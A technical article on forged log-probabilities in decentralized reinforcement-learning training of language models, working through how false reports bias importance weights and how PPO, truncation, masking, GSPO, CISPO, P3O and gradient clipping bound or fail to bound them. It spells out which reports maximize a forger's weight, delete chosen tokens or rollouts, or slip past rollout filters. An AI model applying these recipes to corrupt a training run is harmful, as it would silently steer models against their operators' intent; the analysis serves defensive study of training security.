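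The sign result also applies only to terms that contain the advantage. The default loss in prime-rl adds a penalty of $0.001\log^2(p_\theta/q)$, which pushes $\log p_\theta$ by $-0.002\log(p_\theta/\hat q)$. The push is downward if the reported probability is below the current policy's and upward if it is above, so the worker can determine the direction by what it reports. The coefficient is small, however, and the push for the 0.01 row in the table is −0.006.

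### The extra gradient

Taking the average over what the worker generates separates the honest update from the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\hat\rho A\nabla\log p_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\rho A\nabla\log p_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}_q\big[\rho\,(e^{-f}-1)\,A\,\nabla\log p_\theta\big].$$

The last term is the bias from the false reports. For small errors, $e^{-f}-1$ is close to $-f$, so reporting a log-probability that is 0.01 too low increases the token's contribution by about 1%. The factor can't go below −1, the value at which the token contributes nothing to the update. But reporting one twentieth of the true probability adds nineteen times the token's correct contribution.

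*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) derives a version of this bias for estimating the reward of a new policy from the logs of an old one, for example in choosing which advertisement to show. The paper defines the multiplicative error of a logged probability as the true probability divided by the logged one, which is $e^{-f}$. The bias of the importance-weighted estimate is then the new policy's average of $r\,(e^{-f}-1)$, where $r$ is the expected reward of the action. In the earlier three-token example, if the worker reports 0.05 for the correct token C instead of 0.1, the estimated reward of the current policy is 0.8 instead of 0.4.

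Dudík and colleagues assume that whoever estimates the probability has not seen the sampled action or its reward. An honest numerical error roughly fits that assumption, but a forger can violate it by generating the answer, working out whether it is correct, and then choosing which probability to report.

Deliberately replacing $q$ with a slightly larger number, or setting a floor under it, can make the estimate less noisy but adds some bias. A worker that mildly over-reported the probabilities of only its rarest tokens might therefore help training.

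Under-reporting adds noise as well as bias. Fakoor and colleagues use the normalized effective sample size, which is the square of the mean ratio divided by the mean squared ratio, to measure how even a batch's ratios are. If every true ratio is 1 and the worker inflates the ratio of one token in a hundred to 20, the normalized effective sample size falls from 1 to 0.28. The batch is then roughly as informative as one with 28% as many equally weighted tokens.

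### Constant and selective errors

Suppose a worker shifts all its log-probabilities by the same $f$ and the loss uses token ratios. This multiplies the worker's contribution to the gradient by $e^{-f}$, which changes its influence relative to the other workers but not the direction of its contribution. If the worker supplies 5% of the tokens and reports a tenth of every true probability, its share of the total weight rises to about 34%, assuming true ratios of 1. The direction of the combined update does change if this worker's text differs from the other workers' text, for instance because it received different prompts.

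Rescaling all the weights afterwards doesn't change the forger's share. The verl documentation by Li describes an optional setting that divides every weight by the batch average. The average here is 1.45, so the weight of honest tokens would drop to 0.69 and the weight of the forger's tokens to 6.9, but the forger's share would stay at 34%.

An error that differs between tokens changes the direction of the worker's own contribution to the gradient. In the three-token example, the correct gradient is −0.12 for both wrong answers, A and B. If the worker reports a probability of 0.3 for A instead of 0.6, the gradient becomes −0.141 for A and −0.111 for B. The model then learns to avoid A more than B for reasons unrelated to reward.

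An error that depends on the sign of the advantage is less simple. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline is $b$, and the worker's false reports multiply the weight of every failed token by $k$ while leaving successes alone. For a single prompt, the expected update is

$$(1-b+kb)\times\text{the honest update}.$$

The gradient's direction stays the same because $\nabla\log p_\theta$ averages to zero, so making failures less likely changes the parameters, on average, in the same way as making successes more likely. In the three-token example, doubling the weight of A and B multiplies the whole gradient by exactly 1.1.

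The update's direction changes once it includes several prompts. With $k=2$, a prompt with a baseline of 0.1 gets a multiplier of 1.1 and one with a baseline of 0.9 gets 1.9, so training shifts toward problems the model already solves. Decugis and colleagues derive the same reweighting for fresh data, where the true ratio is 1. They introduced it deliberately by dividing negative advantages by a constant. A worker that can grade its own answers could produce the same effect through the log-probabilities it reports.

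Their experiments therefore give some idea of what sign-selective forgery would do. They trained models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software engineering. Extra weight on successes concentrated the model's probability on a few options, while extra weight on failures spread it more widely. In smaller models, too much weight on failures made the updates nearly the same for every prompt, so they carried little information about what separated right answers from wrong ones.

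The effect isn't always harmful. Decugis and colleagues multiplied failures by 2 to 3.3 in their 7-billion-parameter runs because this kept the model exploring. A forger who under-reported the probabilities of failed tokens by a similar factor might not hurt a small model.

Whether an error is constant also affects where training can settle. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, if the objective contains only the reward, training stays at an optimal policy it has reached only if the weight of each whole answer equals the true ratio times a constant. The constant may differ between prompts but must be the same for all answers to one prompt, except those whose reward equals the baseline.

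This condition is easier to satisfy for forged reports than it looks, because the numerator is still correct. A perfect policy gives every wrong answer a probability of 0, so the computed ratio is 0 whatever positive probability the worker reports. Such a forgery therefore can't change a policy that always produces the only correct text for a prompt, though if there are several correct texts, selective errors can shift probability among them. This protection is limited in practice, because a language model never gives wrong answers a probability of exactly 0, and a forgery can still misdirect it during training.

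Cao and colleagues also find a way to avoid the condition. If the objective penalizes moving away from a reference model, a suitable baseline makes the penalty-adjusted advantage of every text zero at the optimum. A false log-probability has no effect there because it only changes the weight that multiplies this zero. It could still change the path to the optimum and the noise along the way.

### Why the baseline no longer cancels

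A constant baseline normally drops out of the expected update, a result that *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits to the 1992 paper that introduced REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. With true importance ratios, the proof for one token $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\rho\,b\,\nabla\log p_\theta\big]=b\sum_a p_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(a)=b\,\nabla\sum_a p_\theta(a)=0.$$

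With false reports, the middle expression turns into

$$b\sum_a p_\theta(a)\,e^{-f(a)}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(a).$$

The sum is still zero if $f$ is the same for every token, because the factor $e^{-f}$ comes out of it, but it is generally nonzero if $f$ varies. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the general condition that a baseline may be random and depend on the prompt, but given the prompt it must be independent of the sampled text. A selective forgery violates this condition because it replaces $b$ with $e^{-f}b$, which depends on the text.

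The remainder can change the policy even when the rewards contain no information. Suppose all three tokens are wrong and receive a reward of 0, and the trainer subtracts a fixed baseline of 0.1. Each token then has an advantage of −0.1, and their contributions to the update cancel if the worker reports the true probabilities. If the worker reports half the true probability for A, the gradients become −0.021 for A, +0.009 for B and +0.012 for C. The update makes A less likely, although A was no worse than the others.

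When all attempts at a prompt fail, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so false log-probabilities have no effect in this case. FlashREINFORCE subtracts the average reward over a batch of different prompts, which gives every failed answer a negative advantage even if the problem is unsolvable. Selective errors in the log-probabilities would then prevent the failed answers' contributions to the update from cancelling out.

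Training without forged log-probabilities can have the same problem. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that adding a baseline changes the expected update when truncation makes the weights differ from the exact ratio. A related problem is that dropping the ratio altogether pulls the policy toward the worker's distribution.

For a finite batch, the imbalance has a simple formula. Let $R_i$ be the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar R$ the batch average, and $w_i$ the factor by which false reports multiply its weight. With $B$ rollouts and true ratios of 1,

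$$\frac1B\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\,w_i=\mathrm{Cov}(R,w).$$

If the forged factor is correlated with the reward, the weighted advantages no longer sum to zero. In the group of four attempts, doubling the weight of the three failures makes the average weighted advantage −0.19. Hu and colleagues derive the same expression with length in place of $w$, because some loss functions give longer answers more weight.

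They also measured the effect of such an imbalance. Partway through training a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with a Python tool, they switched to a loss that weights rollouts by length, which gave long failures extra influence. After about 150 updates, the average response had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit had risen from 18.8% to 45.3%. The reward had fallen only from 0.430 to 0.403. A forger could also give failures extra influence by under-reporting their log-probabilities, though the growth in length may be specific to weights that depend on length.

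### One false token or many small errors

How far a false number spreads depends on how the loss combines the token ratios. If $f_t$ is the error at token $t$ of a rollout with $T$ tokens, the false factors are

$$\underbrace{e^{-f_t}}_{\text{token ratio}},\qquad \underbrace{e^{-\sum_t f_t}}_{\text{full product}},\qquad \underbrace{e^{-\frac1T\sum_t f_t}}_{\text{length-normalized}}.$$

The length-normalized version is the geometric mean that appears in grail's loss. For a rollout of 1,000 tokens, the three give very different results:

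| False reports | Token ratios | Full product | Length-normalized ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a twentieth of its true probability | ×20 for that token only | ×20 for the whole rollout | ×1.003 for the whole rollout |
| Every log-probability 0.01 too low | ×1.01 for every token | ×22,026 for the whole rollout | ×1.01 for the whole rollout |

Token ratios confine the effect of a false log-probability to its own token, but this also lets a worker increase the weight of a particular phrase in a successful answer without changing the rest. The other two ratios apply one factor to the whole rollout, so a worker can only raise or lower the weight of the entire answer.

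The full product is the most sensitive to small errors, and deliberate errors distort it much more than accidental ones of the same size. If rounding errors are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.32, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4. A forger can instead make every error 0.01 in the same direction, so the errors add up to 10 and change the product by a factor of about 22,000.

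Length normalization removes most of this effect but doesn't limit how large it can get. To multiply a 1,000-token rollout's weight by 20, the worker must lower its reported log-probabilities by a total of 2,996. It can do this by reporting a twentieth of the true probability for every token, or by putting the whole reduction on one token if the trainer accepts a value that extreme.

Because reported probabilities can't exceed 1, the three ratios also have different minimums. A token ratio can't fall below the current policy's probability of that token. The full product can't fall below the current policy's probability of the entire text, which is practically zero for a long answer, so a worker could nearly eliminate the rollout's effect on the update by reporting a probability of 1 for every token. The length-normalized ratio can't fall below the geometric mean of the current policy's token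 probabilities. If the average log-probability in the answer is −0.3, that minimum is 0.74, so over-reporting can do little to reduce the rollout's effect.

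## How much of the distortion does ratio clipping remove?

Clipping the ratio removes most of the effect of extreme false reports but much less of the effect of moderate ones. Nearly every trainer limits its importance ratios because even ratios computed from correct log-probabilities are occasionally enormous, and the same limits restrict what a worker can gain by forging them. The standard clip in PPO and GRPO leaves a large gap because it puts no upper limit on the weight of a token from a failed answer. Several of these limits also let a worker remove tokens of its choice from the update, which it couldn't do if the ratio were unlimited.

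The weight $W$ multiplies $A\nabla\log p_\theta$ for one token. Without a limit, $W$ is the computed ratio $\hat\rho=p_\theta/\hat q$. The bounds below follow from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tested them on forged values.

### The standard clip is open on one side

Suppose the trainer puts the reported probability in the denominator of the PPO or GRPO ratio, as verl's bypass mode does. The weight is then

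$$W=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \hat\rho>1+\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \hat\rho<1-\varepsilon,\\ \hat\rho & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company MiniMax's technical report on a reasoning model, writes PPO's clip as a mask in this way. With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token from a successful answer has a weight of at most 1.2, while a token from a failed answer has a weight of either zero or at least 0.8, with no upper limit. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two ranges and argues that such uneven weights can destabilize training even without forged log-probabilities.

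According to *Stale but Stable*, PPO's clip suppresses gradients that would push the ratio further past its bound, but leaves one side open to keep those that pull it back. If a failed token has a ratio of 20, it has apparently become twenty times more likely under the model since the worker drew it. Lowering its probability looks like a return to the old policy, so the clip lets the gradient through at full weight. But if the worker drew the token with probability 0.2 and reported 0.01, the model may not have changed.

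The clip can also turn a fairly harmless error into a harmful one. When a worker halves every probability it reports and the ratio has no limit, all its weights double and its contribution keeps its direction. Under PPO's clip, the tokens from its successes get a weight of zero and the tokens from its failures get a weight of 2. For rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline $b$ and true ratios of 1, let $k_+$ be the weight of successes and $k_-$ the weight of failures. The expected update for one prompt is then

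$$\big(k_+(1-b)+k_-b\big)\times\text{the honest update},$$

which here is $2b$ times the honest update. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time gets 1.8 times its proper weight, and one that it solves 10% of the time gets 0.2 times. The worker needs no knowledge of the rewards to cause this shift toward easy problems.

### INTELLECT-2 added an upper bound for failures

Jaghouar and colleagues closed the open side with one more parameter, $\delta$:

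$$\min\Big(\min(\rho,\delta)\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\Big).$$

INTELLECT-2 used $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=4$ to keep training stable. Spikes in the loss and gradient had made larger models collapse, and the paper attributes much of this to tokens from bad answers that had very large ratios. It recommends keeping $\delta$ above $1+\varepsilon$, so that the model can still move quickly away from bad answers, but low enough to exclude ratios of a hundred or more. The trainer computed both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so no false report could have entered it. The bound $\delta$ helps against forgery only if another system applies the same formula to reported log-probabilities.

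In such a system, weights would reach at most 1.2 for successes and 4 for failures. If a failed token's ratio exceeds $\delta = 4$, its weight falls to zero, because $\min(\rho,\delta)$ is then a constant and has no gradient. Reporting 0.01 for the failed token with probability 0.2 would therefore remove the token from the update instead of multiplying its weight by 20. To maximize a failed token's weight, a forger has to keep the ratio just below 4 by reporting slightly more than a quarter of the current policy's probability. The worker has only a recent checkpoint, not the current policy, but the two probabilities will be close for most tokens.

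### Truncation and CISPO reward an extreme report

Truncated importance sampling caps the weight and keeps the token:

$$W=\min(\hat\rho,\,C).$$

The rule is the same for both signs of the advantage. Li's verl documentation lists typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for token ratios, and *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, from the documentation for swift, another open-source training library, gives a default of 2. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cap needs tuning and brings back some of the bias that importance sampling is supposed to remove.

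A forger can reach the cap without knowing the current policy, because any sufficiently low reported log-probability gives a clipped ratio of exactly $C$. A value of −20 works as well as a carefully chosen one. For tokens with positive advantage, this cap helps the forger more than PPO's clip does, because PPO's clip removes the token's gradient when the ratio exceeds 1.2.

CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization), the method introduced in *MiniMax-M1*, has the same bounds. Its objective for one token is

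$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A\,\log p_\theta ,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that the trainer treats the clipped ratio as a constant when it differentiates. MiniMax effectively removed the lower bound and tuned only the upper one, so the weight is $\min(\hat\rho,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses the CISPO update as its version of truncated importance sampling. MiniMax has kept the method, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) specifies a lower bound of zero and an upper cap for its newer models.

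MiniMax designed CISPO to avoid losing tokens to clipping. In its early experiments, words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in a chain of reasoning, were rare under the base model. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch, and PPO's clip then excluded them for up to fifteen more updates on that batch. Under CISPO, such tokens keep a gradient however large their ratios become, so a falsely reported probability cannot remove a token entirely. Over-reporting a rare token's probability can still shrink its weight to the current policy's probability of that token.

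Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, as Lambert describes it, sets a stricter cap. It uses one ratio for the whole text, applies no importance correction to texts with positive rewards, and clips the ratio to between 0 and 1 for texts with negative rewards. A false report then can't change the weight of a success or raise the weight of a failure above 1. A worker could still over-report its log-probabilities to bring the weight of its failures close to 0.

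### Masking removes extreme reports

A mask sets the weight to zero when the ratio leaves an allowed range:

$$W=\begin{cases}\hat\rho & \text{if } \alpha\le\hat\rho\le\beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

IcePop, a method for handling the mismatch between training and inference software, masks tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, tests it with a range of 0.5 to 5. Senghaas and colleagues used the same range for INTELLECT-3 and chose masking over a cap to avoid noisy updates from very large ratios. Some masks, such as the one in swift, have no lower limit, so a token keeps its weight whenever its ratio is below the threshold.

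Under INTELLECT-3's rule, a false report can multiply a token's weight by up to 5 if the true ratio is 1, whether the advantage is positive or negative. As with INTELLECT-2's $\delta$, a token whose ratio exceeds the limit contributes no gradient, so a cautious forger would leave some room for changes in the policy. A forger who aimed for a ratio of 2.5 would keep the token inside the range unless its probability under the current policy had doubled, or fallen to a fifth, since the worker's checkpoint.

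INTELLECT-3 also drops an entire rollout if any token's ratio is below 0.00001. A valid log-probability is at most zero, so a worker who reports valid values can trigger this only if the rollout contains a token whose probability under the current policy is below 0.00001. If a trainer accepted log-probabilities above zero, a worker could report +10 for the token with probability 0.2, which would give a ratio of about 0.000009 and drop the whole rollout.

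Implementations differ in which ratio the mask limits. INTELLECT-3 masks $p_\theta/\hat q$, which includes staleness. *InftyThink+* (2026) masks only the ratio between the training and inference policies, then multiplies it by a separate PPO-clipped term. *GLM-5* (2026) uses the same two parts with tighter settings, with an upper mask bound of 2 and PPO bounds of 0.2 and 0.28, so the largest possible weight for a successful token is $2\times1.28=2.56$. For a failed token, the PPO part has no upper limit, but the trainer computes both probabilities in that part, so a false report can multiply the total weight by no more than the mask allows.

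The current default in prime-rl gives much weaker protection for rare tokens. It keeps a token if its current and reported probabilities differ by at most 0.1, whatever their ratio. If the current probability is 0.2, the lowest report that passes is 0.1, which gives a weight of 2. If the current probability is 0.05, a report of 0.0005 also passes and gives a weight of 100. The weight has no upper limit when the current probability is 0.1 or less. This tolerance makes sense for honest errors, since rare tokens often have large ratios and tiny differences in probability, as Miahi's measurements on Macs showed, but a forger can use it too.

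### Rules for whole rollouts

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, clips the length-normalized ratio of the whole answer:

$$\hat s=\Big(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\hat q(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/|y|},\qquad \min\big(\hat s\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\hat s,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big).$$

The experiments used bounds of $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.0003$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.0004$, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. All tokens in a successful answer share a weight of at most 1.0004. For a failed answer, the weight again has no upper bound, but raising it requires a large error in the rollout's average log-probability.

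Removing an answer from the update is much easier. If an answer has 1,000 tokens with true ratios of 1, a successful answer is removed when the reported log-probabilities are too low by an average of just over 0.0004, and a failed answer is removed when they are too high by an average of just over 0.0003. The rule uses only the average, so the worker can put all of this error on one token. Reporting two thirds of the true probability for a single token removes the entire successful answer.

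These deletions would be hard to notice. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet trained more efficiently. Losing many rollouts therefore isn't harmful in itself, but it is dangerous to let a worker choose which ones are lost.

Zheng and colleagues usually recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software, but they suggest that GSPO could use the inference engine's values directly, since a ratio for the whole answer should be less sensitive to differences in precision. That is plausible for independent rounding errors, which partly cancel in an average, but the remaining error can still be large enough to cause clipping. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, their average over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, which is also the distance from a true ratio of 1 to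 the lower clipping bound.

Other systems use the full product of token ratios. Li lists typical caps of 2 to 10 for truncating this product. For a 1,000-token answer, a forger reaches a cap of 5 by making every log-probability 0.0016 too low, an error far smaller than ordinary rounding can produce on a single token. Li recommends dropping rollouts above the cap, instead of truncating their ratios, when the largest ratios probably belong to "garbage/adversarial samples". But this removes forged rollouts only if their ratios exceed the threshold. *Regularized Score Centering*, for instance, drops responses this way and leaves the ratios of accepted responses unchanged.

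### Decoupled PPO leaves the reported number outside the clip

Decoupled PPO, which AReaL uses for text from stale workers, clips the ratio $r=p_\theta/p_{\text{prox}}$ and keeps the behavior policy in a separate weight. With a reported value in that weight, the objective from Hilton and colleagues is

$$\frac{p_{\text{prox}}}{\hat q}\,\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big).$$

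In decoupled PPO, the worker's reported log-probability appears only in the factor outside the minimum, so the clip doesn't bound that factor. The trainer computes $r$ from its own models, so a false report can't change whether the clip zeroes a token's gradient. If the clip is inactive and the outside factor is uncapped, a false report can scale the gradient without limit, for successes as well as failures. Uncapped decoupled PPO is therefore more exposed than ordinary PPO on successful tokens.

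The remedy is to cap the outer factor as well. Fakoor and colleagues note that implementations usually do this, and write the capped factor as $\mathrm{clip}(p_{\text{prox}}/\hat q,\,0,\,c_w)$. With this cap, a false report has the same effect as under truncation.

### One token under every rule

The table applies each rule to the token from the unclipped analysis. The worker drew it with probability 0.2, and the current and proximal policies also give it 0.2, so an accurate report gives a weight of 1 under every rule. In cells with two numbers, the left one is for a successful answer and the right one is for a failed one. For the two rules that use one ratio per rollout, the answer has 1,000 tokens and the other 999 reports are accurate.

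| Rule | Reports 0.1 | Reports 0.06 | Reports 0.01 | Reports 0.5 | Reports 1.0 | Highest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 | 3.33 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |
| PPO or GRPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3.33 | 0 / 20 | 0.4 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 1.2 / none |
| Two-sided clip, $\delta=4$ | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3.33 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 1.2 / 4 |
| Truncation or CISPO, cap of 5 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
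| Mask, 0.5 to 5 | 2 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| prime-rl default | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 for this token, none for rare ones |
| GSPO, whole rollout | 0 / 1.0007 | 0 / 1.0012 | 0 / 1.0030 | 0.9991 / 0 | 0.9984 / 0 | 1.0004 / none |
| Decoupled PPO, no outer cap | 2 | 3.33 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None |
| Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, whole rollout | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.4 | 1 / 0.2 | 1 / 1 |

Reporting a probability of 0.01 for a failed token multiplies its weight by 20 under ordinary PPO and by 5 under truncation, while the two-sided clip and the mask reduce it to 0. Reporting 0.1 doubles the weight under all of the token-level rules.

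### How much influence a cap leaves

A cap on each token's weight also limits a worker's share of the total. Suppose the worker supplies a share $s$ of the tokens and gives each of them the maximum weight $C$, while everyone else's weights are 1. If the gradients are otherwise of similar size, the worker's share of the update is

$$\frac{sC}{sC+1-s}.$$

| Share of tokens | Cap of 2 | Cap of 4 | Cap of 5 | Weight of 20, no cap |
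|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 68% | 90% |

With a cap of 5, a worker that supplies 10% of the tokens gets about 36% of the total weight. With a cap of $C$, a worker gets half the weight once it supplies $1/(C+1)$ of the tokens, which is about 17% for a cap of 5 and 33% for a cap of 2.

The formula is only a rough guide, and it overstates a forger's influence under a mask or a two-sided clip, because the forger has to stay below the bound. A worker with 10% of the tokens gets about 22% of the weight if it aims for a ratio of 2.5 instead of 5. INTELLECT-2's clip allows a weight of 4 only on tokens from failures. If half of the worker's tokens come from successes at 1.2 and half from failures at 4, it again gets about 22% of the weight.

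A worker's share of the weight can also understate its influence. Much of the gradient from honest text is noise that cancels between rollouts, so a worker whose rollouts all push in one direction may have a larger effect than its share suggests. The assumption of similar gradients also leaves out the worker's choice of which tokens to misreport. Tokens with predicted probabilities near 1 have small gradients, so a forger gains more by misreporting tokens whose predictions are less certain.

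A lower cap would reduce all these shares, but it would also weaken the correction for honest workers. A token from an honest worker with a true ratio of 4 would get only half its proper weight under a cap of 2. The operator has to choose a cap without knowing whether a large ratio comes from staleness, numerical error or a forged log-probability.

### Errors within the bounds

No clipping rule corrects a false ratio that falls inside its bounds. The trainer applies the ratio as if it were true, and the worker can vary the error according to the reward. Under INTELLECT-3's mask, a worker could report values that put its failures near a weight of 5 and its successes near 0.5. By the formula for $k_+$ and $k_-$, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time would then get 0.95 times its honest update, and one that it solves 90% of the time would get 4.55 times. (The worker can lower a weight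 to 0.5 by over-reporting only if the token's probability is 0.5 or less.)

Filters on a whole rollout limit only the total of such errors. Li describes a filter that rejects a rollout if its geometric-mean ratio is outside a range such as 0.999 to 1.001, and that can run together with capped token ratios. The geometric mean depends only on the sum of the log-ratios, so a worker can halve the reported probability of one token and double that of another without changing the mean. The rollout still passes the filter, and the two tokens still get weights of 2 and 0.5.

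Another statistic in the same documentation averages $\rho-\log\rho-1$ over the answer. This quantity is never negative, so errors can't cancel. Li suggests thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01. Doubling one token's ratio adds 0.307 to the sum, so in a 1,000-token answer with no other errors, a worker could double the weights of 3 tokens under the stricter threshold and 32 under the looser one. Genuine numerical differences would also count toward the threshold.

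### Deleting inconvenient tokens

When a rule sets some weights to zero, a worker can use a false report to remove a token from the update instead of promoting it. Under PPO's clip, the worker can remove a token with positive advantage by reporting less than five sixths of the current policy's probability. It can remove a token with negative advantage by over-reporting, but only if the current policy gives that token a probability below 0.8. Under IcePop's mask, it can remove any token, whatever its advantage, by reporting a very low probability.

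If a worker consistently deleted "Wait" and "Recheck" from its successful answers, the model would get less reward for checking its work, even though the grader had scored every answer correctly. MiniMax blamed the accidental deletion of such tokens for the failure of long reasoning to develop in its early experiments. A single worker, however, would affect only its own share of the data.

A worker can gain more by deleting an answer than by withholding it, because a deleted answer still counts toward the baseline. In the group of four attempts with one success, if the worker withholds the success, the other three have equal rewards and zero advantages, so the model learns nothing from them. If the worker submits the success but deletes its tokens with false reports, the three failures keep their advantages of −0.25, and training on the group only makes the failed attempts less likely. The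 worker may also get paid for the submitted answer.

Some rules drop only failed answers. One such rule, developed by DeepSeek and included in swift, compares the average log-probability recorded during generation with the current policy's average. If the recorded average is higher by more than a set threshold and the advantage is negative, the trainer drops the answer. A worker could over-report its log-probabilities to keep its failed answers out of the update, or under-report them to retain failed answers that the rule was supposed to remove. Depending on the rest of the loss, under-reporting might also raise the weights of those answers.

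### Effects on other workers' data

Capping each token's ratio does not protect the rest of the batch if the trainer computes part of the update from all the ratios together. For example, verl can divide every weight by the batch average, and Li specifies that this division comes after truncation. If 10% of the tokens are at a cap of 5 and the rest average 1, the batch average is 1.4, so the honest workers contribute 29% less to the update than they would without the forger.

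Masking can instead increase the weight of the remaining tokens. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), on a model that reads text from images, divides the loss by the number of tokens that pass an IcePop mask. If false reports remove 10% of the tokens, each remaining token counts for 11% more. In the group of four, assuming answers of equal length, removing the success changes the average advantage from 0 to −0.25. A fixed denominator would give −0.19. The system skips the update if no token in a mini-batch passes.

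*Stale but Stable* sets its clipping boundary from the staleness of the current batch, which it measures by the log-ratio between the current and behavior policies. This measurement would include any falsely reported log-probabilities, so a worker could shift the boundary for text it didn't generate.

The rule most exposed to this problem is P3O (Policy-on Policy-off Policy Optimization), which Fakoor and colleagues adapted to language models. It sets one cap for all tokens from the normalized effective sample size of their ratios:

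$$e=\frac{\mathrm{mean}(\hat\rho)^2}{\mathrm{mean}(\hat\rho^2)},\qquad W=\min(\hat\rho,\,e).$$

The cap $e$ is never above 1, which in some ways makes it the best protection against inflated weights. Honestly reported tokens with ratios of 1 get the same weight $e$ as any under-reported token, so the forging worker's share of the weight can't exceed its share of the tokens. But the worker can reduce $e$ for every token. In the earlier example, with one ratio in a hundred inflated to 20, the cap falls to 0.28. In a batch of a million tokens with true ratios of 1, one token with probability 0.2 and a reported log-probability of −20 lowers it to about one millionth. The model would then learn almost nothing from that batch's rewards, unless the software limited the ratio before calculating $e$.

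P3O also has a penalty on the distance between the current and behavior policies, with a coefficient of $1-e$. Fakoor and colleagues estimate the distance at each sampled token by $\log\rho+1/\rho-1$. Differentiating this gives an upward push on $\log p_\theta$ of

$$(1-e)\Big(\frac1{\hat\rho}-1\Big).$$

The push is zero when the report is accurate and the ratio is 1, but it can be large when the worker over-reports. Suppose other false reports have lowered $e$ to 0.28, and the worker reports a probability of 1 for a failed token whose true probability is 0.2. The penalty pushes the token's log-probability up by 2.88, while the reward term, with an advantage of −1, pushes it down by only 0.2, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the failed token. Capping the reward weight doesn't limit the damage if the reported number also enters a penalty with a large coefficient. In prime-rl, the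 coefficient of the corresponding penalty is only 0.001. Fakoor and colleagues designed P3O for log-probabilities from a trainer's own engine, where nobody has a reason to manipulate the ratios.

### Clipping the whole gradient

Trainers usually have one more limit, which applies after they have added up all the tokens. Gradient-norm clipping shortens the total gradient $g$ if it is longer than a threshold $c$:

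$$g\ \leftarrow\ g\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big).$$

Jaghouar and colleagues set $c=0.1$ for INTELLECT-2 and report that thresholds this low delayed the gradient growth that tended to precede a collapse. When log-probabilities are forged, the limit prevents a single batch with an enormous false ratio from producing an equally large gradient.

Clipping doesn't reduce the forger's share of the gradient. If $h$ is the honest part of the gradient and $m$ is the false part, clipping multiplies $h+m$ by one number, so both parts shrink by the same factor. This can shrink an honest part that would have passed unchanged on its own. Suppose the clipping limit is 0.1, $h$ has length 0.1, and $m$ has length 0.9 and is at a right angle to $h$. The total length is about 0.91, so clipping multiplies both parts by about 0.11. The honest part shrinks to 0.011, and the update goes almost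 entirely in the forger's direction.

Limiting each worker's share of the update would require clipping its gradient to a maximum length before adding the gradients up. The trainer would have to keep the workers' gradients separate, and an owner could get around the limit by registering many workers. With a single limit on the sum, a forger that supplies text for every batch can also push the update in the same direction at each step. These pushes add up over the run, while the noise in the honest gradients tends to cancel.

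## What happens in experiments when the log-probabilities are wrong?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on forged log-probabilities. Fanucci and El Hassani call a reported probability an attack surface, but in their lab comparisons that use the sampler's probabilities, the trainer receives the true values. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) puts malicious participants into decentralized GRPO training, but they attack by submitting bad text.

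The closest evidence comes from studies of unintentional mismatch between training and inference. In several experiments, ordinary numerical error stopped a model from learning or made a run collapse. In the clearest case, the clipping threshold caused the damage, not the incorrect importance weights themselves.

### Why honest numbers differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. BF16, a 16-bit format that many systems use for language models, has a spacing of 0.0078 between neighboring values just above 1. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.008. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and two programs rarely group them the same way.

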